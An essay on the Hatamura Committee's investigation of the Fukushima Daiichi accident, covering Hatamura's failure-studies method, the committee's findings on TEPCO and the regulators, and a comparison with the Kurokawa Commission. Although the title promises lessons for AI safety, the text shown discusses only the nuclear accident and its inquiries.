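# The Hatamura Committee on the Fukushima Accident and Its Lessons for AI Safety

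## The committee and its method of analysing failure

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 and sent a tsunami over the seawall of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. As Suzuki (2026) recounts in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*, the water flooded the underground switchboard and an emergency diesel generator, while collapsing pylons cut the external power line. Some generators survived, but the flooded switchboard could no longer distribute their power. The reactors that had been running therefore lost all alternating-current power, a condition called a station blackout.

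Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and at Fukushima the cooling failed. Yotaro Hatamura, the engineer who led the government's inquiry, described what happened next in Frontline's interview *Yotaro Hatamura*. The water around the fuel boiled away, the rods melted and slumped to the bottom of the vessel, and their zirconium surface reacted to produce hydrogen, which leaked into the buildings and exploded. Three reactors melted down. The inquiry's *Interim Report* dates the explosions at the Unit 1, 3 and 4 buildings to between 12 and 15 March. More than 110,000 people left their homes.

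Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant. Its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), issued guidelines and advised the government.

On 24 May 2011 the Cabinet decided to set up an inquiry outside this structure. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, or Hatamura Committee, had ten members, all nominated by the prime minister, and could not compel anyone to speak. According to the *Introduction* to its final report of July 2012, it interviewed 772 people, all with their consent, for a total of about 1,479 hours.

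*Member of the Investigation Committee*, the list of the committee's ten members, includes a former chief prosecutor, a former high court judge, a diplomat, a radiation researcher, a writer and the mayor of a town in Fukushima Prefecture. None of the ten held a post in reactor engineering. The summary of the first meeting, held on 7 June 2011, records that one member, the historian Hitoshi Yoshioka, asked that nobody with a stake in the matter should serve, even in the secretariat (*第１回 東京電力福島原子力発電所における事故調査・検証委員会 議事概要*, 2011). The secretariat consisted of officials from various ministries and agencies, assisted by eight outside experts. Experts led its three investigating teams, which studied the social background, the technical causes and the measures to limit the damage.

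### From "cause and result" to the failure scenario

Hatamura, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, came to the job from failure studies (*shippaigaku*), a discipline he founded to analyse failures so that people elsewhere can use the knowledge. Hatamura (2005) explains his approach in *Structure and Expression of Failure Knowledge Database*, a guide to the public collection of cases that the government's Japan Science and Technology Agency built under his supervision. He begins by complaining that companies work hard to compile their failures but hardly anyone uses the compilations. He thinks people write the cases in a way that stops readers with different machines and concerns from finding what is relevant to them.

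Hatamura objects to explaining a failure by a cause and a result, as most people do, because this implies that the result follows whenever the cause is present. It ignores the occasions when the cause was present and nothing happened. An organisation that thinks this way removes the cause it has found and considers the matter closed, and Hatamura suspects that this has often led to the same failure again.

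Hatamura borrows a more detailed model from engineering, in which an input acts on a system and produces an output. In a failure, a *trigger* acts on a system with certain *characteristics* and produces a result. Only the result is visible, so the investigator has to work back to the likely trigger and characteristics, then verify those guesses. Hatamura adds *restrictions*, the conditions the system is subject to, which also affect whether the failure occurs. He says that in ordinary speech the trigger and the characteristics together are "the cause", and people often call the restrictions "the background".

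Hatamura gives a small example in which someone carelessly forgets to turn off a switch and a fire starts. He divides this into a cause (carelessness), a human action (here an omission, not turning off the switch) and a result (the fire), and he calls the sequence a scenario. Neither the cause nor the action is enough on its own to produce the result. Carelessness, for instance, usually doesn't lead to a fire.

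One can extend his example. Forgetting to turn off a lamp wastes electricity, but forgetting to turn off a heater next to a curtain can burn the house down. The heater and the curtain are characteristics. If the household could not afford a heater with an automatic cut-out, that would be a restriction.

The action in the middle of a scenario is easy to leave out, and Hatamura gave Frontline an example from the accident. TEPCO wrote in its internal documents that "it stopped", referring to an emergency cooling system at reactor 3, but the committee found that a person had stopped it. Anyone filling in a scenario would have had to ask who did what.

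### The mandalas and the climb to a lesson

The database needed a fixed vocabulary so that scenarios could be compared. Hatamura's team arranged it in three diagrams of concentric rings, one each for causes, actions and results, and called them mandalas after the Buddhist images of the universe. The inner ring of each holds ten top-level headings, and the next ring holds more specific ones: 27 for causes, 24 for actions and 29 for results. Specialists in a given field can fill in a third level further out. The two inner levels are meant to serve any field, although the team drew them up for mechanical engineering, materials, chemical plants and civil engineering.

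Hatamura groups the causes by who is responsible for them:

| Responsible | Top-level headings | Second-level headings |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Ignorance; carelessness; ignorance of procedure; misjudgment; insufficient analysis or research | 14 |
| Organisation | Poor concept; poor value perception; organisational problems | 9 |
| Neither individual nor organisation | Poor response to change in environment | 2 |
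| Nobody | Unknown cause | 2 |

In the last two rows, "Neither" covers projects whose physical or economic surroundings changed faster than anyone could adapt, and "Nobody" covers phenomena that lay beyond existing knowledge or that no one had reported in that setting before. Hatamura uses "poor value perception" for companies whose internal rules override those of society, and for safety supervisors who assume that somebody else will take responsibility.

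The action mandala separates what people do to objects (planning, production, use) from human behaviour itself, in normal or changed circumstances. The results range from a malfunctioning part to damage to society. They also cover harm that has not happened yet, including near misses and small problems that will certainly grow.

The forgotten switch is coded as "carelessness", then "non-regular movement", then "bad event". The method is meant to give the same code to a person who runs into a wall because he was looking to one side. Once a database holds many cases, common scenarios appear as dense bundles of lines between the three layers, and a user can see which combinations tend to end badly.

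But two careful people could code the same fire differently. The action mandala also has a heading for inaction, in a different group, and a forgotten switch would seem to fit there at least as well. Hatamura is suitably modest, summing up the spirit of the work as "Not perfect, but close".

Hatamura wants lessons that people can apply beyond the original failure. The compiler starts with concrete details and works towards general concepts, widening the view from the individual to the organisation and then to society. Hatamura draws this path as a spiral staircase that winds inward to the centre of the mandala. At the top is a scenario general enough for someone unfamiliar with the original failure to use. That person then goes down a staircase of their own, from the general scenario to their own equipment. For the switch, the general lesson might be that if safety depends on a step that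 nothing reminds people to take, someone will eventually leave it out. A hospital or an airline could use that lesson but could do little with an account of one particular fire.

### Eight principles for the inquiry

Hatamura, in his *Inaugural Message from the Chairperson of the Investigation Committee*, set down eight points, which the members discussed and adopted at their first meeting:

1. Investigate according to Hatamura's approach.
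2. Produce a report that can stand up to critical evaluation after 100 years.
3. Answer the questions of the Japanese public.
4. Answer the questions of people around the world.
5. Do not pursue individual responsibility.
6. Grasp accurately what happened.
7. Understand the background.
8. Replicate the accident in experiments, and preserve its remains "in dynamic condition".

In the *Introduction* to its interim report of December 2011, the committee explained that the first point, which sounds autocratic, meant freedom from conventional approaches and openness to the other members' ideas. It drew up a list of the public's questions, including whether such a tsunami had really been impossible to foresee and why nobody had prepared for a total loss of alternating current. To understand what happened, it set out to reconstruct the whole history in chronological order instead of looking for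 a single cause.

Hatamura called the fifth principle extremely important, and the committee gave two reasons for it. The first is that an inquiry needs the people who were there to tell it everything, and they won't if they fear that it will hold them to account. The second is that investigators have the benefit of hindsight. Hatamura (2011) said in *The 6th Press Briefing of the Investigation Committee* that investigators who have the overall picture can see measures that would have limited the damage, but that the people responding at the time had no such picture, so one cannot blame them.

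At the committee's last meeting, Hatamura said that the principle had caused no difficulty at all and had brought in a great deal of cooperation (*第 13 回 東京電力福島原子力発電所における事故調査・検証委員会 議事録*, 2012). Toshio Takano, the former prosecutor, added that the voluntary basis had never kept him from getting the kind of interview he wanted. To check the accounts, the interviewers asked one person after another what they had seen, thought and felt at a given moment, and looked for contradictions.

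Still, these are the committee's own judgments of its interviews, and no one repeated the inquiry with subpoenas to check them. Although witnesses were willing, the committee complained in its concluding chapter, *総括と提言* ("Wrap-up and Recommendations"), that TEPCO had not properly examined some important measurements until asked to explain them. It also complained that TEPCO's internal investigation had left contradictions between staff statements and physical evidence unresolved.

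Committee members could still make judgments under the no-blame approach. Yoko Hayashi, a lawyer on the committee, wrote in her closing comment that the operator obviously bore primary responsibility for the accident.

The 100-year standard was hard to meet in the thirteen months the committee had. In O'Reilly's *The 2011 Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, members later described having to report as quickly as possible while still meeting high standards of proof. Kunio Yanagida, the writer who served as deputy chair, pointed out that investigations of ordinary air and rail accidents take about two years. Hatamura said one would have to wait 100 years to find out whether the report would last.

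The influence of failure studies is clearest in the Chairperson's Remarks at the end of the final report, which Hatamura meant as lessons that would last. In *Comments at the Press Conference by Chairperson of the Committee Dr. Hatamura*, Hatamura (2012) conceded that accident reports do not normally contain such remarks. He wanted to turn the particulars of the accident into knowledge that people in other fields could use. For example, the NSC had once ruled that there was no need to consider a long loss of power, and afterwards nobody did. He drew from this the general lesson that things people consider impossible also occur.

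Hatamura's seventh principle concerned background, by which he meant the habits that everyone accepts and the matters that everyone stays silent about because they can't find a good moment to speak. At the first meeting, Yasuro Tanaka, the former judge, had pressed for an explicit study of organisational causes alongside technical ones and human error. The committee examined organisations at length but got less far with individuals. Yanagida told the last meeting that the committee had run out of time for a human-factors analysis, a close study of the conditions behind the mistaken judgments of manufacturers, managers and engineers on site. This is a serious gap for an inquiry based on Hatamura's method, because he treats human action as the link between cause and result.

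The committee did not carry out the reproduction experiments. Its members had conceded from the start that nobody could literally replicate the accident, but Hatamura explained in the Chairperson's Remarks that he had meant small tests, using whatever materials were practical, under conditions equivalent to the real ones. The two he most wanted would have examined why the water-level gauges gave false readings, and how the hydrogen formed and what route it took out. He blamed no one in particular for the missing experiments and asked other institutions to do them. Radiation also kept the investigators away from the reactors, so they could not settle exactly where and when the main equipment broke. Some of these questions stayed open for years, and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *福島第一原子力発電所事故* (2018) surveys what was still unexplained about the accident.

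Despite the first principle, the mandalas do not appear to have played a large part in the committee's reports. Neither the *Interim Report* nor the *Final Report* has a heading for a mandala or a failure scenario, and the recommendations and the Chairperson's Remarks do not use the diagrams. The chapters cover the plant, the government's response, the measures outside the site and the state of prevention beforehand, much as in any large inquiry. For a theory of organisations, the committee's discussion of safety culture drew on the British psychologist James Reason's idea of the "organizational accident", in which decisions by managers or rule-makers, far from the scene and long before the event, create the conditions for it. The inquiry adopted failure studies' refusal to blame, interest in background and wish for a general lesson, but not its classification system.

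### Leveson's objection to chains of events

That may have been for the best, because the classification is open to an objection that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She criticises models that explain an accident as a chain of events, each leading to the next. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the corrosion weakens the metal, and the tank bursts. The analyst chooses where the chain begins, and in practice tends to stop tracing it back at an event that is easy to fix or a person who is easy to blame. Such a chain can include only parts that break and people who err, but in a complex system, especially one that runs on software, every part can work as specified and the combination can still cause a disaster. The chain also leaves out some of the most important influences, such as years of cost-cutting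 that gradually reduce safety margins, because they are not events.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe as long as people, organisations and devices enforce certain limits on its behaviour. Accidents happen when that enforcement is inadequate, often because those in control are wrong about the system's state.

This criticism applies only partly to Hatamura. His "characteristics" are standing conditions of the system, so an explanation that includes them cannot stop at the person who forgot the switch. His "restrictions" make room for slow pressures such as money. Leveson uses the similar word "constraint" for a limit that somebody must uphold to keep the system safe, whereas Hatamura's "restriction" is a condition that puts pressure on the system and may contribute to the failure. He has no term for the party responsible for upholding the limit, or for the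 feedback that would have shown that party the limit was slipping.

The bigger difficulty is that neither the trigger nor the characteristics have a mandala. The database form merges them into "cause" and records each case as a single numbered sequence from cause through action to result, so the form is not as good as Hatamura's theory of failure. It also suits a no-blame method poorly, because it first divides causes by who or what "is to blame" and assigns half of the ten top-level headings to the individual.

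The choice of a starting point is arbitrary, and Hatamura's best reply to this objection is his demand that investigators verify their guesses. But he expected much of that verification to come from experiments, and there were none at Fukushima.

The two approaches differ on reactor 1, where the operators believed that the valves of the isolation condenser, an emergency cooling device, were open when they were shut, and the water-level gauge also misled them. An analyst using Leveson's model would focus on the operators' false picture of the plant and then ask why nothing corrected it. Hatamura asked that question too, and answered that nobody at the plant had any experience of running the device. However, someone coding the case from the cause mandala could easily choose "Misjudgment of Situation", which belongs to the group of causes for which an individual is responsible.

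## What the committee found about TEPCO and the regulators

The Hatamura Committee accepted that a natural disaster started the accident, but attributed the scale of the damage to poor preparation by TEPCO and the regulators and to mistakes during the emergency. In most cases, somebody had based a decision on an assumption years earlier and never gone back to check it.

### A short power cut

TEPCO's planning matched the NSC's ruling on long power losses. Its emergency procedures assumed that alternating current would return within hours or a day, but the committee pointed out that nobody had written down how it would be restored. In a 2002 report, TEPCO claimed that a total loss of alternating current would develop slowly and leave plenty of time, but the committee could find no basis for this claim.

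In late February 2011, staff at Fukushima Daiichi practiced responding to an earthquake that cut external power to one reactor and disabled its emergency generator. In the exercise, the generator started working again after a while, and the staff only had to cope until then.

This is a reasonable way to prepare for an ordinary fault, but it fails when one event takes out the power lines, generators and switchboards together. TEPCO had done little to keep its backup equipment apart. It also had no plan for losing direct current, the battery power that runs instruments and many valves. When both alternating and direct current failed, the staff had no instructions, training or stock of equipment suited to the situation. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also found TEPCO unprepared for a long loss of both.

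### The tsunami estimate of 2008

TEPCO had more warning about the tsunami. These are the heights it worked with at Fukushima Daiichi, and the wave that came:

| Date | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s | Original licence | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–5.7 m |
| May–June 2008 | An earthquake like that of 1896 at Sanriku, moved to the sea off Fukushima | 9.3–15.7 m |
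| October 2008 | Research on the ninth-century Jogan tsunami | 8.6–9.2 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m (TEPCO); over 14 m (the committee) |

The licence figure comes from World Nuclear News' *Fault lines in Japanese nuclear regime*. The 2002 method considered only tsunamis that had left reliable records of their height. But in July of that year, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that an earthquake of the kind that causes large tsunamis could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In its calculation of May and June 2008, TEPCO worked out what would happen if the warning was right.

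TEPCO's managers decided that such a wave would not come. They asked the civil engineers to study the question and planned a survey of old tsunami deposits, but left the plant's defences unchanged. TEPCO gave NISA its results in September 2009, in May 2010 and on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. NISA felt no urgency either. On 3 March TEPCO had asked the officials drafting a new earthquake forecast to reword it so that readers would not think the Jogan earthquake was one of a recurring series. The committee suspected the company of trying to avoid pressure for stronger defences.

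TEPCO maintains that the 2008 figures were trial calculations based on hypothetical assumptions. This defence has some merit. The seismologists interviewed for the committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the final report, had not generally expected a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima and had disagreed about whether a large tsunami could start there. The Central Disaster Management Council, which sets national disaster policy, had left out areas with no record of a large earthquake, against the advice of the earthquake and tsunami experts on its own panel.

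TEPCO could have prepared for a flooded switchboard room without being sure that a 15-metre wave would come. It had estimated the probability of a tsunami above the design height at roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, and concluded that the risk was not high. Over forty years, that is about a 1 in 250 chance of an event that could disable several reactors at once.

TEPCO later conceded much of this. In December 2012, its internal reform task force admitted that the company had not thought disasters beyond its assumptions would occur, and had not followed international recommendations that could have reduced the damage (Claims Journal, 2012). In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives charged with negligence. The ruling does not contradict the committee, which had asked what could have reduced the harm, regardless of legal fault.

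### Severe accidents and the safety myth

A severe accident is one that goes beyond what a plant's designers planned for and seriously damages the reactor core. Japan began work on measures against such accidents in 1992, and operators had them in place by about 2002. The measures were voluntary and addressed only mechanical failure and human error. The regulators intended to add earthquakes and tsunamis but did not, partly because probabilistic safety assessment, the standard technique for estimating such risks, was ready for earthquakes but not for other natural hazards. The committee did not accept this as an excuse, because it thought operators should use whatever methods exist and allow for their limits.

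The planners had also not expected serious accidents at several reactors at once. At Fukushima, trouble at one reactor hampered work on its neighbours, and TEPCO's specialised teams coped badly with tasks outside their usual duties. On 11 March Masao Yoshida, the plant's superintendent, asked for a plan to use fire engines to pump water into the reactors. The manuals did not cover this, so each team assumed it was another team's job, and nobody seriously worked on it until the early hours of the next day.

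The committee traced these gaps to the safety myth, the belief among operators and officials that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. It found that NISA had spent its time on individual problems, such as TEPCO's falsified data in 2002 and the earthquake damage at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007. NISA knew Japan's rules were falling behind international standards, but it did not get to the larger task of updating them.

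In 2006 NISA actively resisted the NSC's plan to adopt a new approach from the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which people within 3 to 5 kilometres of a plant would leave as soon as a release threatened. NISA objected that a reactor's containment would not fail and that the existing emergency zone of 8 to 10 kilometres was enough. It also argued that it had spent years telling residents that no serious accident would occur, so it could hardly ask them to prepare for one. NISA's director, Kenkichi Hirose, reportedly told the NSC over lunch not to "wake a sleeping child". The NSC gave way, and during the Fukushima accident five years later the government had to order everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave.

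 NISA's earlier reassurances had become a reason for not protecting people.

### The emergency centre and the radiation forecasts

Japan's emergency plan put a local command post, the off-site centre, in charge of the response. The planners assumed that its communications would work and that no large radioactive release would reach it. The earthquake cut most of its communications, and the building had no protection against radiation, so the staff had to move out.

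The move contributed to soldiers leaving 35 patients behind at Futaba Hospital, inside the evacuation zone. On the morning of 15 March, officials from the centre attended a first rescue of patients by soldiers, then left because their headquarters was relocating. When a second group of soldiers arrived, nobody was there to tell them about the 35 patients in a separate building.

A computer system called SPEEDI was supposed to forecast where radioactive material would spread. It normally used data on the release from the plant, but that data never came, and officials concluded that SPEEDI was useless for evacuation. SPEEDI could still calculate where the wind would carry an assumed release of one unit, and operators were running such forecasts. The forecasts could not show what dose anyone would receive, but they could help people choose when to leave and which road to take.

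The committee examined how the wind forecasts could have helped people on 15 March, when the government told those living between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant to stay indoors, but many left anyway. The forecasts showed the wind blowing inland until early the next morning, and some residents of Minamisoma and Namie who left after about 3 p.m. may have travelled along the path of the plume. The committee thought they could have kept their exposure low by waiting until about 7 a.m. on 16 March.

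### The isolation condenser at Unit 1

The isolation condenser cools a reactor by passing its steam through pipes in a tank of cold water. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Unit 1 had two such systems, A and B. Each had four valves, with 1 and 4 inside the containment vessel and 2 and 3 outside it. Normally only valve 3 was shut, and opening it started the cooling.

Both systems started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. Operators shut off system B at 15:03 and controlled the pressure by turning system A on and off. System A happened to be off when the tsunami struck, according to TEPCO's *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1*.

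The loss of power then made valves 1 and 4, inside the containment, close automatically, according to Modern Power Systems. TEPCO thinks they did not close completely, because the tank of system A was later found 65% full instead of the usual 80%. The Science Council of Japan estimates that they closed almost completely and that the condenser stopped working from then on.

Some battery power returned temporarily, and lamps in the control room showed that valves 2 and 3 of system A were shut. At 18:18 an operator tried to open them, and staff saw steam coming out. Opening these outer valves could do little while the inner ones were nearly closed, although the steam seemed encouraging.

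The committee found that the shift team, the plant's emergency headquarters and TEPCO's head office all failed to work out the condenser's true state from the information they received. The employees it interviewed knew the equipment about as well as the manufacturers did, but they had not practised reasoning about it in an emergency. Staff made a similar mistake with the water-level gauge. Its reading stopped changing for a long time, but nobody suggested that the water might have fallen below the level the gauge could measure.

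The following coding in Hatamura's scheme is only an illustration, not the committee's own:

| Part of the scenario | Possible coding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Organisational problems | TEPCO had not trained staff to judge the condenser's state without power |
| Action | Human behaviour in changed circumstances | Staff treated the condenser as working |
| Result | Damage to equipment and to society | The core melted, and radioactive material escaped |

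Someone who named "misjudgment" as the cause would probably recommend more careful operators, or training in a dark control room if they named "organisational problems". Neither category covers the valves closing by themselves just as the instruments failed. A more general lesson would be that if a safety device changes state when the power fails, staff need a way to check it without power.

### What worked

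Hatamura argues that investigators should also look for what he calls the "passage to success". In *Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Power Accident* (2013), he proposes asking, for each decision, which choice would have led to a better outcome.

The tsunami also hit the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, so the two plants' responses can be compared. At Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi, operators shut down an emergency cooling pump before they had a replacement ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. At Daini, the staff first checked that the next method worked, and one employee told the committee that this was the natural thing to do. Daini's staff also sent pressure and temperature readings to their headquarters every hour, whereas nobody at Daiichi took the equivalent readings at Unit 2 until 14 March. Daini still had external power, which made everything easier, but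 the committee judged Daiichi's response inadequate even after allowing for this.

Improvisation helped at Daiichi. Fire engines pumped water into the reactors through the fire-extinguishing pipes, and workers connected batteries totaling 120 volts to operate relief valves from behind the control panel. Hatamura thought the good judgment of people on the front line may have kept the accident from getting worse.

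The town of Miharu also acted well. It gave out iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid, to about 95% of the residents it meant to reach. The prefecture told the town to take them back because the national government had given no instruction to distribute them, but the town refused. The committee declined to criticise Miharu and suggested that local governments should be able to make this decision themselves.

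### The seven remarks and the main recommendations

Four of Hatamura's seven closing remarks concern what people leave out of their plans. They are that things considered impossible also occur, that people see what they want to see, that everything changes, and that one should consider every possibility and prepare fully. At his December 2011 briefing, he had said the underlying problem was that people have to set a boundary before they can think about anything properly, and afterwards forget that anything lies outside it.

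Another remark is that creating a framework does not make it work, as the off-site centre and SPEEDI showed. The remaining two are that people should acknowledge danger and discuss it openly, and that they should look with their own eyes and think for themselves.

Planners cannot literally "consider every possibility", as Hatamura's own point about boundaries implies. His 2013 article describes a more practical version, which he calls inverse planning, where planners assume that the accident has already happened and work out how to limit the damage. They can then prepare for a reactor losing power even if they have not foreseen the cause.

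The committee's *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012), an English summary of its recommendations, applies similar thinking to organisations. Engineers usually calculate risk as probability multiplied by damage, and the committee accepted this for ordinary machines. But it wanted preparations for disasters that could devastate a wide area, however unlikely they were. It did not explain how much preparation is enough, which is a difficulty because money is limited and one can imagine any number of catastrophes.

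A second recommendation, that an institution make sure somebody keeps examining unlikely events, helps a little with this. Planners had often listed such events as "residual risks" or "remaining issues" and then done nothing more about them.

The committee also proposed "deficiency analysis from the disaster victims' standpoint". Officials would imagine that they or their families lived near the plant and ask what would happen to them in the worst case, including whether a warning would reach them, which way they should go, and who would move the hospital patients. The committee applied this to the 2006 dispute and noticed that NISA's much-praised evacuation drills involved at most a few hundred residents per municipality. It added that evacuation plans must work even if every safeguard inside the plant has failed.

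Finally, the committee wanted a regulator independent of any organisation that might improperly influence it, with its own authority, money and expert staff. In September 2012 the government replaced NISA and the NSC with the new Nuclear Regulation Authority.

### Two criticisms

Lukner and Sakaki, whose *Lessons From Fukushima* compares the main investigations, object that the committee left the regulators' failures and the origin of the safety myth largely unexplained. The committee did partly explain them. Hatamura said that people created the myth to calm public unease, and the 2006 episode shows how it then constrained the officials who repeated it. The committee also mentioned NISA's small staff and heavy workload. But these points explain how the myth lasted better than why a regulator adopted it. The Kurokawa Commission blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come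 to serve the industry.

Kitamura, a specialist in nuclear safety, criticises appeals to safety culture (the shared attitudes and practices that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety) as hard to put into practice. This seems right about the committee's general demand that everyone in the industry rebuild their safety culture, which gives managers little specific to do. The comparison with Daini is more useful because a manager can check whether staff test the next pump before they stop the current one.

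### Ten years later

In 2019 a Japanese think tank, the Asia Pacific Initiative, set up the 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident to find out whether anyone had acted on the lessons of the earlier inquiries. The commission's *Acknowledgments* (2026) list 20 meetings between August 2019 and March 2020 and an interview with Hatamura. Its report first came out in Japanese in 2021.

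The commission found that reform at TEPCO was "still only midway". On regulation, Suzuki (2026) warned in *Conclusion* of a new safety myth. A Japanese article from March 2021 quotes the commission's judgment that Japan had worked hard to remove the immediate causes of the accident but had been timid about the deeper ones. Hatamura raised a similar concern in 2013 when he questioned the use of stress tests to decide whether plants could restart, which a plant can pass while still facing a hazard that nobody has recognised.

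In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first it had restarted since the accident. The commission's assessment of the company was about five years old by then, so TEPCO may have improved since.

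## How the Kurokawa report differed

Opposition politicians did not want the Cabinet to investigate its own handling of the accident. According to Lukner and Sakaki's *Lessons From Fukushima*, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), whose governments had promoted Japan's reactors, also feared that the new government would use the Hatamura Committee to blame the LDP. The Diet created its own commission by a law of 30 October 2011. Its ten members began work in December under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. They reported in July 2012, the same month as the Hatamura Committee.

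### Powers and openness

The Kurokawa Commission describes its work in its English summary, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The two inquiries compare as follows:

| | Hatamura Committee | Kurokawa Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The prime minister | The Diet |
| Time taken | About 13 months | About 6 months |
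| People interviewed | 772 | 1,167 |
| Hours of interviews and hearings | About 1,479 | More than 900 |
| Hearings | Closed | Mostly public |
| Power to demand documents | None | Yes, through the Diet |

The commission broadcast all but the first of its 19 meetings online, in Japanese and English, although it heard some key witnesses in private. It also surveyed evacuees and received 10,633 replies. It reported that when the government ordered the first evacuation, at 21:23 on 11 March, only a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew about the accident.

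The commission's legal power to demand information, which the Hatamura Committee lacked, was useful at least once. NISA had told the operators that they did not need to consider a station blackout, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. When NISA failed to answer several requests for information about this, the commission used its power to demand it.

Hatamura defended closed interviews by arguing that openness would make it harder to learn anything new. His committee also spent longer with each person, averaging nearly two hours compared with about 46 minutes for Kurokawa's commission. Long private interviews seem better for learning what an operator believed when the electricity failed, while compulsory powers seem better for finding out what an agency agreed with a company.

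### Earthquake or tsunami

Both inquiries accepted that the earthquake cut the plant's external power, but they disagreed about whether it also damaged the reactors. The Hatamura Committee thought the tsunami had done the critical damage, because the emergency generators started normally after the earthquake and stopped only when the water came. The Kurokawa Commission thought the shaking might have cracked a pipe at Unit 1, causing a leak too small for the instruments to show. It said such a leak could drain tens of tonnes of coolant over ten hours and lead to a meltdown. If the earthquake did cause a leak like this, higher seawalls alone would not protect other reactors in earthquake zones.

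The commission's summary was inconsistent about earthquake damage at Unit 1, calling it a possibility and then, a few paragraphs later, a conclusion. The commission also suspected that TEPCO blamed the tsunami because the company could call a tsunami unexpected. That suspicion was a good reason to check TEPCO's account, but it isn't evidence that the earthquake caused a leak.

The commission had asked for further investigation, and Japan's new regulator published its results in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014):

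| Clue at Unit 1 | Kurokawa Commission | Nuclear Regulation Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Possible slow leak | Could lose tens of tonnes in ten hours | At most 2.3 tonnes, from a reactor holding about 205 cubic metres |
| Loss of emergency power supply A | May have come before the flood | Came between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59, as the flood reached the building |
| Water on the fourth floor | Did not come from the spent fuel pool | Sloshed out of the pool and escaped through gaps in an overflow chamber |
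| Nobody heard the safety relief valve | The valve may not have worked | Before the tsunami, the isolation condenser kept the pressure too low to open it |

The regulator found no sign of a leak in the plant data from before the tsunami. Its containment pressure calculations also ruled out any leak faster than the plant's operating rules allowed, and it used that limit to get the figure of 2.3 tonnes.

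Why the operators stopped the isolation condenser remained unsettled. They had told the commission that they were checking for a leak because the pressure was falling fast, but TEPCO said they were following a limit on how quickly the reactor could cool. Although the commission had held its hearings in public, the National Diet Library, which holds its records, refused the regulator's request to see its interviews with the operators.

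A leak caused by the earthquake therefore looks unlikely to explain the meltdown. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly found no indication that the shaking had affected the plant's main safety features.

### Regulatory capture

The Hatamura Committee attributed the regulators' failure mainly to unexamined assumptions and a shortage of staff, technical knowledge and authority. The Kurokawa Commission was harsher, accusing NISA and TEPCO of colluding and putting their own interests ahead of public safety.

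The Kurokawa report's best evidence concerns earthquakes. In 2006 the NSC issued stricter guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their plants against them by June 2009. TEPCO's early checks showed that Fukushima Daiichi needed many reinforcements. The company postponed its own deadline to January 2016 and had reinforced nothing at Units 1 to 3 by the day of the accident. NISA knew the work was late but did not insist on it.

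The commission also blamed the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' lobbying group. When the regulators began moving to make severe-accident measures compulsory in 2010, the federation lobbied them to slow down. The utilities wanted to avoid lawsuits and having to modify reactors that were already running. TEPCO's managers kept a list of risks to the nuclear business that included losing public trust and running the reactors less often, but not a severe accident.

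The U.S. National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes two career paths that tied government and industry together. In *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), retired officials take jobs in industry, and in *amaagari* ("ascent to heaven"), industry experts move into government. Each side needed the other's scarce technical knowledge, but an official who hopes for a job at a utility has a reason not to upset it.

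Capture is a good explanation when the industry pushed and NISA gave way. It is a weaker explanation of why TEPCO had not adopted the measures known as B.5.b, which American regulators ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to help plants cope with extreme damage. The Kurokawa Commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had adopted them. But the National Research Council pointed out that TEPCO failed to find out about them even after they became public. Hatamura's explanation, that people did not look beyond their assumptions, seems to fit this failure better.

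The two explanations also overlap, since the Kurokawa Commission wrote that a lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture. Even honest officials have to rely on the company that produced a tsunami estimate if they can't judge it themselves. An independent regulator therefore also needs its own experts.

The Kurokawa commission wanted a permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator, and it wanted minutes of the regulator's meetings with operators to be published. Hatamura's committee also called for an independent regulator but said much less about collusion. Lukner and Sakaki found that the main inquiries largely agreed on the basic problems: poor preparation, no real safety culture, weak regulation and bad crisis management. TEPCO's internal inquiry disagreed on some points.

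The two panels disagreed more sharply about Prime Minister Naoto Kan, whose office gave instructions directly to the plant. The Hatamura Committee thought this was inappropriate but found that it had little effect on what the plant did. The Kurokawa Commission thought the instructions had made the accident worse by disrupting the chain of command.

### "Made in Japan"

The best-known phrase in the Kurokawa report, which calls the accident a disaster "Made in Japan", comes from the "Message from the Chairman" on page 9 of the English summary, which Kurokawa alone signed. He wrote that the disaster's fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, and listed reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, devotion to "sticking with the program", groupism and insularity. If other Japanese people had been in charge, he added, "the result may well have been the same".

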